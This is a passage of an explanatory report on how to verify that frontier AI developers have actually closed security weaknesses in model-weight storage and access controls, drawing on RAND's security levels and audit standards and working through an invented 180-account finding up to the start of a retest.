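# Verifying that AI developers close security weaknesses in model weights and access controls

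## What protects model weights, and what it means to close a weakness

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, therefore protect their weights with access controls, the rules and mechanisms that determine which people, programs and machines may read, change or move them. Security reviews find weaknesses in those controls, and developers then report that they have fixed them. Verifying such a report means establishing with evidence that the weakness is gone, that it has not come back, and that nobody took the weights while it was open.

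Most of the vocabulary for this work comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for the paper, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies.

### Why a theft cannot be undone

A frontier model costs far more to train than to run. RAND cites training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models, against an estimated half a cent or less to process a thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process). To run a stolen model, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights themselves. The thief also escapes the developer's filters, usage monitoring and account bans, because these all run on the developer's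 own servers.

A developer cannot disable stolen weights the way it can disable a stolen password by changing it. The thief's copy works just as well after the theft is discovered, whatever the developer does to its own copies. By 2024, RAND counted at least one and arguably two irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

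Deliberate releases give some idea of what can happen after weights are stolen. In the opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safety guardrails have appeared since OpenAI published the model's weights in 2025. A thief might prefer to keep a stolen model secret, in which case the developer would have no more control over it than over a published one and would know less about where it is.

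### Where the copies sit

A developer usually has several copies of a model's weights to protect. RAND considers five environments: training, research, the company's internal use of the model, the public service that customers use over the internet, and deployments that another organisation runs on its own premises. Each environment adds copies. During training, the cluster saves checkpoints, which are complete snapshots of the weights so far. Each group of inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests, loads a working copy into memory. Backups duplicate some of these files, and a partner's cloud may host any of the copies.

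An attacker needs only the least protected copy of the weights, and RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" as a separate attack route. Researchers may copy weights to another server to do their work. At the second of its five security levels, RAND accepts that untracked copies may exist inside the company network, but asks developers either to block copies that break the storage rules or to search for them regularly. A claimed repair is therefore hard to judge without a list of the copies it covers, since tighter permissions on the production servers don't protect a backup stored elsewhere.

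### The main protections

The most basic protection is to check who is requesting access and to give each account only the permissions its job requires. A password alone is weak proof of identity, so from the second level up, RAND also asks for a physical security key. For the third level, it suggests allowing at most 100 people to run their own code against the weights through an interface that limits output, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Permissions lapse unless someone renews them. The experts did not agree on these numbers. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

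Requiring approval from two people protects against a single employee who is corrupt or whose account an attacker has taken over. RAND recommends it for every update to sensitive code. For each authorised copy of the full weights, it recommends several approvers, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. People usually get round the rule through a bypass, such as a "force submit" option for emergencies or the ability to edit files directly. If the system has a bypass, the second approval is optional in practice, and a reviewer who tests only the normal route will not notice.

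Encryption makes stored weights useless to anyone without the key, so the key needs protection too. If one administrator's account can fetch both the encrypted file and the key, the encryption will not stop whoever controls that account. RAND therefore requires developers to hold keys in a dedicated key management system. Weights are also exposed when the model runs, because a machine must ordinarily decrypt them first. Confidential computing is meant to protect them at that stage, with hardware that shields data while the processor is using it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it as a next step, though in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production.

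Limits on outgoing data can protect weights because the files are so large. Some frontier models fill a terabyte or more, while a researcher needs to take out very little by comparison. One option that RAND describes is a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to take out a terabyte. An attacker may need less than the whole file, however, because a copy rounded down to 4 bits per weight still performs decently and part of a model may be dangerous on its own. RAND therefore advises assuming an effective size at least ten times smaller than the file. For a terabyte model that is at most 100 gigabytes, which one account could remove in about eight years. But RAND's example allows 50 such accounts, and an attacker who controlled all of them could remove 100 gigabytes in two months. A cap on the server's total output is much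 stronger. At RAND's example figure of 400 kilobytes an hour, removing 100 gigabytes would take more than 28 years. Experts disagree about whether such limits are workable for developers. Some called them incredibly useful, while others called them ineffective and ruinous to legitimate work.

Logs record which account accessed the weights and when. RAND calls for them even at its lowest security level. From the second level up, it calls for storing them where entries can be added but not edited, because an intruder with administrator rights could otherwise erase traces of the intrusion.

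For physical security at the third level, RAND calls for at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints between any public space and the machines, frequent sweeps for intruders, and routine sweeps for planted devices. One such device, a USB cable that costs $180, can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Measures against insiders include background checks, new screening every six months for people with access to the weights, and training in what to report. RAND cites a US Department of Defense finding that in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of exfiltration, people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes before the arrest. Loyalty offers limited protection because a foreign agency can pose as anyone, including a campaigner for a cause the employee already supports.

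A RAND report identifies 38 ways to get at model weights, in nine categories, and warns that extra investment against one category does not make up for a gap in another. So a repair closes one route and leaves the others unchanged. When RAND (2024) announced the report, it said that none of the report's priority measures was widely used, although developers could put all of them in place within a year.

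### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, then asked what a developer would need to stop each class. The answers form five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers, and experienced ones who attack at random | Access logs, multifactor login, basic encryption |
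| SL2 | Professional opportunists: individual hackers, and capable groups making untargeted or low-priority attempts | Weights on servers only, hardware security keys, penetration tests by an outside firm |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, including terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | A few central storage locations, interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
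| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, of a kind the top nations can run more than 100 times a year | Output limits enforced in hardware, confidential computing, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, mathematical verification of key hardware, eight independent layers of security |

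RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. It says systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, whereas an SL5 system is one for which a developer could plausibly make that claim. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on the higher levels ranged from believing that SL3 measures would stop everyone to believing that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A claim to have reached SL4 is therefore less certain than a claim to have reached SL2. However, SL2's threat model leaves out insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks for a system at that level.

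RAND did not offer the lists of measures in its 2024 scale as a complete standard or a compliance regime, which makes the scale harder to use for checking repairs. "The company falls short of SL3" is a fair overall judgment, but engineers and testers need to know which specific requirement a specific system fails before they can fix the weakness or test the repair.

Later work has refined the scale, most usefully for this purpose at SL3. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out 262 controls for reaching that level, adapted from a catalogue that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. The controls target 31 of the more feasible attack routes, and RAND estimates that a developer could put them in place within six to 12 months. Two unnamed people told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3,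 according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, but Reuters could not verify the report.

In a 2024 report, RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Nevo, who co-wrote that report, proposed a national programme to get there in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force describes an effort to write a standard for the level, with more than 50 participants from AI companies, data centre operators, chip providers and elsewhere. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first revision in May as *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) set out a design for SL5 facilities that builders could start on now with proven technology. The design is for running finished models, with fixed software, little connectivity and restricted physical access.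 RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and it does not bring ordinary commercial services up to SL5.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) renames the original levels "weight security levels" (WSL1 to WSL5) and adds a parallel set for the research know-how behind a model. A company might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its know-how, so "level 4" is now ambiguous unless the writer specifies which set it belongs to.

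### Five things that "fixed" can mean

Suppose a review finds that a service account, which is an identity used by a program instead of a person, can read the backups of a model's weights. The account belongs to an old evaluation tool that should have lost this access long ago. The company may later describe the weakness as fixed in any of these five states:

- Planned. The storage team has opened a ticket and set a date. The account can still read the backups.
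- Changed. An engineer has removed the permission, and the configuration file shows the new rule. Nobody has checked whether the account can still get in some other way, for instance through a group that it belongs to.
- Tested. A tester has logged in as the account and tried to read the backups, directly and through the group. The system refused both times.
- Still working later. Three months on, a tester has repeated the attempts and the system still refuses. This was not a foregone conclusion, because an automated script could have restored the old permissions from a template in the meantime.
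- Risk accepted. One team turns out to depend on the tool, so an executive with the authority to decide has let the account keep its access until the end of the year, and has recorded the reason. The account can still read the backups.

The first and last of these leave the weakness as open as it was when the reviewer found it. Accepting a risk can be a sensible decision, especially if the team adds a temporary safeguard such as an alarm on every read by that account, but calling that decision a fix is misleading.

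A good deal of damage happens between planning a change and making it. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. According to RAND, a patch for that flaw had existed for more than two years, but nobody had applied it to that computer.

A change can also fail to do what its author intended. RAND's list of attack routes includes known flaws that the vendor's patch only partly fixes. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the catalogue behind the SL3 controls, distinguishes the strength of a protective function from assurance, the measure of confidence one can have in that function. The engineer's edit to the permission concerns strength and gives no assurance by itself. The tester's failed login gives some, but only for the routes the tester tried.

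Assurance also becomes outdated. For SL3, RAND asks developers to keep a "gold image", a protected reference copy of all the software that matters to the security of the weights, and to compare the running systems against it frequently. A mismatch may come from an intruder or an honest mistake, and RAND wants it corrected either way because small mistakes degrade security over time. A closure criterion, a test that the parties agree on before the repair begins, should determine which of the five states counts as closed.

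### Whether anyone used the weakness first

The failed login shows that the account cannot read the backups today. It doesn't show whether anyone used the account to read them last spring. This matters only moderately for many weaknesses, but a repair cannot recover weights that have already been stolen. Closing a weakness in access to weights therefore requires searching past access logs as well as testing the repair. RAND expects something close to this even at SL1, where a security team of perhaps one person should audit the logs after a breach as well as find and close the flaw. When a weakness turns up in a review, nobody yet knows whether there was a breach, so the developer searches the logs to try to find out.

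In the example, the investigator would first save the logs, because deleting the account might also delete its history. The period to examine runs from the day the account first had the permission, which may be years before the review, to the day the engineer removed it. Within that period, the investigator looks for every read of the backups by the account, or by anyone able to act as it, and compares the amounts of data read and their destinations with what the evaluation tool needed. The investigator also adds up the reads over the whole period, because a thief who takes a little each day can avoid setting off any daily alarm. The investigator then checks whether the account created new keys, permissions or copies of the weights, since these would survive the repair.

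A search that finds no unexplained reads is reliable only if the logs are complete and accurate. If the permission existed for two years and the company keeps logs for 90 days, the search has covered about an eighth of the exposure, and the accurate entry in the record is "no unexplained reads in the last 90 days; earlier period unknown". The result is also unreliable if the system logged changes to files but not reads, or if an administrator could have edited the entries. Short retention is a particular problem with the most capable attackers. RAND notes that most of them remain inside a system for years before anyone discovers them.

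If the search finds a large read that nobody can explain, the repaired permission still protects the next model. But the finding is now an incident, and the developer has to plan as if someone else has the weights.

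## Recording a weakness so that its repair can be tested

A closure criterion is one line in a finding, the record a reviewer writes when a weakness is discovered. An engineer will use the finding to design the repair, a tester will use it to attack the repair, and a director may use it to decide whether the company can accept the risk. Most of them were not at the review, so they have to guess at anything the finding leaves out.

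### What a finding contains

IAS's *Assessment Findings* (2025), a course for people who assess organisations for accreditation, gives the shortest list of parts: the requirement, the condition that the assessor observed, and a reference to the evidence. Public auditors in the United States use a longer list from the Government Auditing Standards, or "Yellow Book", published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. GAO's *Requirements*, the part of the Yellow Book on evidence and findings, lists four elements: criteria (what ought to be so), condition (what is so), cause (why the two differ) and effect (what follows, or could follow, from the difference). The major changes in GAO's *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024) concern quality management and financial audits, so they don't affect this list.

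A finding with these parts describes a weakness but commits nobody to repairing it. Control CA-5 in NIST's catalogue addresses this by calling for a "plan of action and milestones". The plan documents how an organisation intends to correct the weaknesses found in an assessment, and the organisation chooses how often to update it. CA-5 is brief and does not mention an owner. A handbook from CMS, the US agency that runs the Medicare health insurance programme, shows such a plan in daily use. CMS staff must establish the root cause of a weakness before they enter it in the plan. They then add a named contact, the resources needed, dated milestones and a completion date.

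For AI developers, the most direct equivalent is control A&A-06, on remediation, in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). Under this control, a company that trains models should keep a risk-based plan for correcting audit findings and regularly report its progress. An auditor checks that each corrective action traces back to a finding and is taken at the right level, which may be the model, its data or the infrastructure. The auditor also checks that high-risk issues come first, that accountable people such as risk officers have approved the plan, that the relevant teams hear about progress, and that someone has retested the fixes.

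Most of the examples in A&A-06 concern a model's behaviour, such as bias and hallucination, and the check on retesting refers only to "remediated models". Repairing a storage permission does not change the model, so a developer could meet the wording of that check without testing the permission. An auditor of weight security should insist that the check cover infrastructure too. Neither CA-5 nor A&A-06 calls for the closing test to be written down before the repair begins.

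### An invented finding: 180 accounts

In this invented example, a reviewer at a frontier developer counts 180 accounts that can read the stored weights of an unreleased model. Thirty of those accounts have a documented need.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Company access policy: an account may read an unreleased model's stored weights only if the model's security lead has approved a documented need |
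| Condition | On the day of the review, 180 accounts could read the weights; 30 had a documented need and 150 did not. The count covers the company's own storage and backups |
| Evidence | The list of permissions that the reviewer extracted, the query that produced it, and the register of approvals |
| Cause | The permission template for new storage folders gives read access by default to every account in the research group |
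| Consequence | Whoever controls any one of the 150 surplus accounts could copy the model. Nobody yet knows whether this has happened |
| Severity | High |
| Owner | The head of storage, who has the authority to change the template |
| Due date | 30 days after the reviewer found the weakness |
| Temporary safeguard | Each of the 150 accounts can read at most 1 gigabyte of weights a day, and the security team gets an alert when one reaches the limit |

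The closure criterion needs more room than a table allows, and some of the other entries need explaining too.

The reviewer extracted the permissions personally because, as GAO advises, evidence that auditors get by direct observation is generally more reliable than evidence they get indirectly. If the storage team had supplied a spreadsheet instead, the reviewer would have needed to find out how the team had checked its accuracy. Keeping the query also lets a tester run it again after the repair and compare the two counts.

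The cause deserves the most scrutiny because it determines what the engineer changes. GAO's *Conducting the Engagement* distinguishes faults in a control's design, its implementation and its operation. The template has a design fault because it works exactly as its author intended and the result still breaks the policy. If the template were sound but an engineer had attached it to the wrong folders, the fault would lie in implementation. If the company relied on a manager to review the access list every quarter, and the manager approved it without reading it, the fault would lie in operation, and rewriting the template would not fix it.

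A reviewer can test the stated cause by creating an empty folder from the template and seeing who can read it. The reviewer can also trace each of the 150 accounts back to the template. If ten of them got access some other way, there is a second cause that repairing the template won't fix.

The temporary safeguard limits each account to 1 gigabyte a day, so one account could take 30 gigabytes before the due date. An attacker would need at least four of the accounts to take 100 gigabytes in that time, which may be as much of a terabyte model as they need. The safeguard therefore helps much more against one dishonest employee than against an intruder who has taken over a whole team's accounts. It also needs an end date, or the company may treat the limit as the repair.

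Two of CMS's rules on due dates are worth copying. The time allowed for a repair runs from the day someone identified the weakness, however long the paperwork takes. Once the agency has reported the due date upwards, nobody may change it. A late repair is marked "Delayed", and the record keeps the original date alongside a new estimate and an explanation.

CMS also gives examples of bad milestones. For a system whose security scans miss part of the network, "Ensure vulnerability scanning covers the entire environment" is inappropriate because it only restates the problem as an instruction. The acceptable version has five dated steps, beginning with a review of the inventory and ending with a scan that someone checks against that inventory. The storage team's plan might be to apply the daily limit by day 3, correct the template by day 10, settle or remove the 150 permissions by day 20, and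 use the remaining ten days for testing and further repairs. The team has to correct the template before it deals with the permissions, because otherwise each new folder would restore the access being removed.

### Setting severity for model weights

GAO has auditors judge a deficiency by the size of its likely impact, its likelihood and its nature, including whether it resulted from misconduct. Auditors should consider deficiencies together as well as individually. That advice suits model weights, because an unneeded permission is more serious in a company that also deletes its access logs after 90 days. To apply these criteria to weights, a reviewer needs to consider the attacker, the copies of the weights, the model and the chance of detection.

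RAND's five attacker classes can be used to rate how capable an attacker must be to exploit a weakness. A weakness that any disgruntled employee can exploit is more urgent than one that requires a leading intelligence agency, because far more people can exploit it. The 180-account weakness is among the easier ones to exploit. Suppose each account has a one in a thousand chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one is compromised is then about 3 percent with 30 accounts and between 16 and 17 percent with 180. Nobody knows the true figure, and the accounts' risks aren't independent, since a single fraudulent email may deceive several people. Even so, most of the risk here probably comes from accounts with no documented reason to read the weights.

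The number of copies within reach affects the repair more than the harm, because the repair has to cover every copy. A fault in a template is worse than the same fault in a single folder because every folder made from the template has it, possibly including folders for other models. The reviewer should count those folders before choosing a rating.

The model's abilities limit how much harm a theft could cause. If the developer has already published the weights, unnecessary read access to them hardly matters. An unreleased model is harder to rate because the developer may not have finished testing it. Until it has, the cautious course is to assume that the model has the most dangerous abilities the developer considers plausible.

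Detection should lower a weakness's severity only if it would interrupt the copying of the weights. NIST asks organisations to review their access records regularly but lets them choose how often. Over a connection that carries 100 megabytes a second, 100 gigabytes takes about 17 minutes to copy and a terabyte takes less than three hours. A weekly review would reveal the theft days after it had succeeded.

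The rating should start from the harm a theft would do and be lowered only for obstacles that would actually stop one. Averaging the four considerations would be a mistake because good logs would then offset a dangerous model. In the invented case, a theft would be about as harmful as any the company could suffer. The reviewer chose "high" rather than "critical" because every login requires a physical security key and nobody can reach the storage directly from the internet. Another reviewer might reasonably disagree, so the record should include the reasons for the rating.

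### Where general scores mislead

Many security teams rank weaknesses with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on a few of its properties. An attacker can exploit the 180-account weakness over a network, without difficulty, from an ordinary account and with no help from a victim. It exposes the weights completely but doesn't let anyone alter them or make them unavailable. Under CVSS version 3.1, that combination has a base score of 6.5, or "medium".

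The score is low because CVSS measures damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a theft of weights affects only confidentiality. Even if the attacker needed no account, the score would rise only to 7.5, below the 9.0 at which "critical" begins. The score is also the same for one surplus account as for 150, and for a toy model as for the company's most capable model. An analyst can correct part of this with an optional setting for how much confidentiality matters to the organisation, which raises the example to 8.3, but a list sorted by base score does not reflect that correction. CVSS is more useful for its original purpose of comparing flaws in software that many organisations run.

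The US government has been changing how weaknesses are assessed in the cloud services it buys. According to a notice from FedRAMP, the programme that certifies those services, its 2026 rules require providers to evaluate whether a weakness is likely to be reachable over the internet and likely to be exploitable. Coalfire's *FedRAMP NTC-0014* gives 7 December 2026 as the deadline for providers to adopt the rules. Lunato and Hughes, writing for the cloud company Knox Systems, list the eight factors that FedRAMP expects providers to weigh: criticality, reachability, exploitability, detectability, prevalence, privilege, nearby vulnerabilities and known threats. They point out that the CVSS base score is not one of these factors.

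These factors suit weights better than a base score does, although considering reachability over the internet can understate the risk from employees. The storage in the example is not reachable from outside, but the people best placed to misuse it already work for the company.

### A weak closure criterion and a strong one

A weak criterion for the invented finding would be "Excess access removed". An engineer could meet it in an afternoon by removing the 150 accounts from the folder, and the finding would be closed. That night, the training system would save its next checkpoint in a new folder, where the template would let all 180 accounts read the newest weights.

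The criterion "only 30 accounts have access" is no better, because they might be the wrong 30. Some users of the other 150 may need access for reasons nobody wrote down, and cutting them off would encourage people to share logins or make private copies. But if the criterion requires only a documented need, a manager could meet it by writing 150 justifications without removing anyone.

A strong criterion would close the finding only when a tester from outside the storage team has recorded all of these results:

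1. Wherever the company stores the model's weights, including backups, every account with read access has a current need that the security lead approved individually.
2. A new folder made from the template gives nobody read access until an authorised person grants it, and a new member of the research group gains no access by joining.
3. Accounts that lost their permission cannot read the weights, either directly or through a group, and approved accounts still can.
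4. No access has returned after the next run of every automated script that sets permissions.
5. The search of past access logs is finished, and the finding records what it showed and any period for which logs are missing.

The engineer's next step depends on which of these tests the repair fails. If the template test fails, the cause is still there. If an old account can still get access through a group, the storage team has missed that route. An unexplained read in the logs would start an incident investigation but would not reopen the permission work.

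The owner and the reviewer should agree on the criterion before the repair starts. An engineer who already knows what the repair does will naturally propose a test that it passes. If the owner and reviewer need to amend the criterion later, perhaps because the company has replaced its storage system, they should keep the old wording in the record, with the reason for the amendment.

The finding should also name the person who may close it. CMS lets a system's own security officer close low and moderate weaknesses, subject to spot checks, but only a separate risk adviser may close high and critical ones. When a penetration test found the weakness, the testing team closes it after a retest. Under these rules, the head of storage could not close the 180-account finding.

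### How findings get lost

Some findings are lost before anyone attempts a repair, often without dishonesty. Vague wording is the most obvious way this happens. If the reviewer had written "access to weights is too broad", the storage team could have removed five accounts and truthfully reported an improvement, and no later tester could have shown that the finding was still open.

Whether to merge findings is harder to judge. CMS has staff record duplicate or similar weaknesses in one plan to avoid inconsistencies, which makes sense if two reviewers have reported the same fault. But suppose someone combines the 180-account finding with one that has a different cause, such as an old service account that can read backups, under the title "weights access clean-up". Once the template is fixed and most of the work is done, the combined entry looks finished, but the service account still has its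 access. Two findings should share an entry only if the same repair and the same closing test would settle both. Even then, each finding needs its own number so that an auditor can trace every past result with evidence, as the Cloud Security Alliance recommends.

Lowering a weakness's severity rating can lead to its neglect, since a lower rating usually brings a later deadline and a less senior audience. The change is justified if, for example, the reviewer overlooked a hardware limit on outgoing data. Trust in the colleagues who have access is a much weaker reason, because insiders are a prominent threat to model weights. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) warns that providers who regularly rate weaknesses "not likely exploitable" without careful thought are more likely to suffer harm from one they misjudged. Doing so recklessly or deliberately puts a provider's certification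 at risk. An AI developer can guard against unjustified changes by keeping the original rating visible and requiring either the reviewer's agreement or a named executive's decision to lower it.

Findings tend to go unowned when several teams are involved. The storage team maintains the template, the research team decides who is in the group, and the security team found the problem, so each can reasonably expect another to act. The owner must be one person who can fix the cause. Assigning the finding to a compliance officer may separate the record from the repair work. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) strongly discourages separate processes run by compliance departments unless they draw their data directly from the teams that maintain the service.

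A finding's scope can also leave out the people and places most likely to cause trouble. The reviewer's 180 accounts came from the company's own storage and backups. If a cloud partner holds another copy, that count omits the partner's administrators and any contractor who logs in through its system. NIST advises organisations to also identify systems beyond their direct partners, and to make sure that exchanges of information with those systems stop when nobody can verify their controls. For weights, that would mean sending no further checkpoints to a partner whose access list the developer cannot check. Until someone examines the partner's copy, it needs its own open finding, with an owner and a due date, because repairing the company's template will not change who can read that copy.

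## Testing whether the repair works

On day 20 of the invented case, ten days before the due date, the head of storage reports that the team has corrected the template and dealt with all 150 surplus permissions. A tester from outside the storage team must now establish whether this is true, and the reliability of the tester's answer depends on the evidence behind it.

### Five kinds of evidence

The table starts with the weakest kind of evidence and ends with the strongest.

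| Evidence | In the 180-account case | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management's statement | The head of storage reports that the surplus access is gone | That a named person takes responsibility for the claim | Whether the claim is true |
| Documents | The change ticket, the new template, a screenshot of the permissions | What the team meant to change | Whether the running system matches the paperwork |
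| Live settings | The tester reads the permissions on the storage system itself | What the settings allow at that moment | Routes that those settings don't govern |
| Repeating the control | The tester logs in as a removed account and creates a new folder from the template | That the control works in the cases tried | Other cases, and other days |
| An independent attempt to defeat the control | Testers look for any way to reach the weights, within agreed limits | Resistance to testers with that much time and skill | What a more capable or more patient attacker would find |

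An organisation can sincerely report that it has fixed a weakness and be wrong. In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal agencies to fix flaws in certain Cisco firewalls. CISA reported in its *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* that multiple organisations believed they had applied the necessary updates but had not reached the minimum safe version. Some federal agencies had marked devices as "patched" after installing a version that was still vulnerable, according to a CISA notice quoted by SecurityWeek. CISA found these cases by analysing data the agencies had reported, without needing to attack a firewall. Reviewing documents can be a good way to show that a repair is incomplete, even though it rarely proves that a repair works, so it makes sense to do it first.

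Live settings are more reliable evidence than a ticket, but their effect often depends on another system. A folder's permissions might name only a group called "research leads", while a separate directory determines who belongs to that group. A tester who reads only the folder's settings learns little about how many people can open it. Logging in with an account whose access was removed and trying to open the folder tests both systems at once.

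Security teams get the strongest kind of evidence from penetration tests, in which assessors try to get round a system's protections. The text of NIST's control, as Open Security Architecture reproduces it, describes these tests as measuring resistance within constraints that include time, resources and skills. A report should therefore state the constraints, as in "Two testers with an ordinary research account found no way in after ten days". If it says only "penetration test passed", a director can't tell whether the testing lasted more than an afternoon.

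GSA's *Conducting Penetration Test Exercises* (2024), a guide from the US General Services Administration, requires penetration tests to run on live production systems so that the results reflect the real risks. A tester can follow that rule without touching any weights by putting a worthless decoy file in the live storage and trying to read it. The decoy should be small because the temporary safeguard in the invented case still allows each account 1 gigabyte a day, so if the system refuses a tiny file, the refusal must come from the repaired permission. The tester also has to check that the decoy has the same permissions as the weights, because otherwise it isn't a fair substitute.

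Weaker kinds of evidence are still useful when stronger evidence is available. Penetration testers may spend ten days on the network without ever looking at the template, in which case their failure to get in doesn't show that the storage team fixed the cause. Who collects the evidence also matters. For AI developers, the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors check whether independent auditors verified the repairs from earlier audits. A developer's own retest would not satisfy this check.

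### Examine, interview and test

NIST sorts the same evidence differently. Its guide SP 800-53A, the companion to its catalogue of controls, is meant to help assessors verify that controls exist, meet their stated objectives and achieve the desired results (NIST 2022). *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri 2024) adapts the guide's procedures for companies and other outside organisations that hold sensitive government information. It sets out three methods: examining things such as policies, settings and records; interviewing the people involved; and testing a mechanism or activity by exercising it under specified conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do.

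These methods don't form a ranking. Reading a policy and inspecting live permissions both count as examining, but inspecting live permissions is much better evidence of a repair. Testing can mean anything from one failed login to a long penetration test.

The guide's worked example concerns privileged accounts, which have powers that ordinary users lack. The assessor has to determine whether the organisation has defined who may hold such accounts, whether only those people hold them, and whether those people must use ordinary accounts for ordinary work. The assessor can examine documents such as access policies, lists of administrators, audit records and configuration settings, interview administrators or security staff, and test the mechanisms that restrict privileges.

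The assessor selects from these lists, and Ross and Pillitteri don't specify how many methods or objects an assessment needs, so an assessor could use the procedure properly without testing anything. Anyone reading a repair assessment should check which methods the assessor used on the repaired control, because they can't tell from the procedure's name.

Each determination is either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", and the second also covers cases where the assessor could not get enough information. That is a good default for repairs. If the tester isn't given access to the backups, the result for backups is "other than satisfied" and the finding stays open.

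An earlier revision of the guide, NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, defines two measures of thoroughness. Depth is how rigorous and detailed the assessment is, and coverage is the range and number of things assessed. Both run from basic through focused to comprehensive. Testers know nothing about the system's internals in basic testing and know them well in comprehensive testing. Comprehensive testing is better for checking access to weights, because the likely thieves include employees who already understand the storage system. A tester who starts from nothing may spend most of the time learning what those employees know.

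### A control that looks right and a control that has worked

On day 21, the tester can read the corrected template and see that it gives nobody access by default, which is evidence that the repair is well designed. For evidence that it works in practice, the tester has to check the folders that people and programs have created since the correction, and there may be very few of them by then.

Financial auditors have a standard for a very similar problem. When a company's controls over its accounts are so poor that a serious error could get through, auditors report a "material weakness". The company may later want to show investors that it has fixed the weakness before the next annual audit. *AS 6115*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, sets out how an auditor can report on whether the weakness still exists.

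Management must first accept responsibility for the controls, evaluate those it believes address the weakness, assert that they work, support the assertion with sufficient evidence and present a written report. The auditor cannot complete the engagement if any of these is missing. The auditor should also obtain signed statements from senior managers, ordinarily including the chief executive and the chief financial officer, and a refusal to sign counts as a restriction on the audit. Signed statements are the weakest kind of evidence, but they are still compulsory here because they make someone answerable for the rest of the evidence.

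The standard also requires a "stated control objective", which serves as a closure criterion. Management and the auditor must both be satisfied that the weakness would no longer exist if the company achieved the objective. The weak criterion "Excess access removed" would not meet that requirement. If a weakness is so pervasive that management and the auditor struggle to identify all the objectives it affects, PCAOB considers it probably unsuitable for a separate report and leaves it to the full annual audit. An AI developer might apply the same reasoning to a finding such as "staff do not take security seriously". No single retest could show whether that had been fixed, so the reviewer should break it into testable findings.

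Next, the auditor gathers evidence about every control needed to meet the objective, including older, unchanged controls. The auditor cannot give an opinion on evidence of good design alone. The tests must also cover an adequate period. The PCAOB does not set a number of days because controls operate at different frequencies. An auditor can usually judge a daily reconciliation sooner than a company-wide control, and can typically test a control over period-end reporting only at a period end.

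For the 180 accounts, then, the tester can judge the template fairly soon if programs create new folders every day. If the repair also depends on a manager's quarterly access review, the tester has to wait for at least one review and inspect what the manager did. The Cloud Security Alliance similarly lists SOC 2 Type II reports, which cover how controls operated over a period, among the outside reports that auditors should obtain.

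Sometimes the auditor must check the result as well as the control. The PCAOB gives the example of a company that miscalculated its reserve for bad debts. The auditor tests the new controls over the calculation and ordinarily also checks that the reserve itself is fairly stated. For model weights, the auditor would test the process for approving access and also check who can read the files.

The PCAOB also limits how much an auditor can rely on other people's tests. In one example, a company had failed to reconcile bank accounts at 50 subsidiaries. The auditor could test some locations personally, check other people's tests at a few more and review the results for the rest. If the company had only one cash account, the auditor would probably have to do most of the work personally. A developer's main store of weights is like the single account, so the tester should not accept the storage team's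 results for it.

Under the standard, if anything restricts the scope of the work, the auditor must decline to give an opinion or withdraw, and may not issue a qualified opinion. The opinion applies to one weakness on one date. The auditor also asks what has changed between that date and the date of the report, and reads any relevant internal audit reports from that period. A tester who finished on day 25 should do the same before signing on day 30.

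The PCAOB precedent has weaknesses when applied to model weights. The engagement is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can choose not to have one. PCAOB also lets management conclude that a material weakness no longer exists because it has become less severe. A developer could similarly cut 180 accounts to 60 and argue that the remaining problem was minor. A closure criterion agreed in advance prevents this by requiring an approved need for each account. Finally, a company can correct its financial statements after an error comes to light, but a developer cannot undo the theft of its weights.

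### The retest, in order

In the invented case, the tester works through six steps.

1. Repeat the original test. The tester runs the reviewer's saved query again without changing it. It now returns 41 accounts: the 30 that already had a documented need and 11 that the security lead has since approved. The tester matches each account with its approval.
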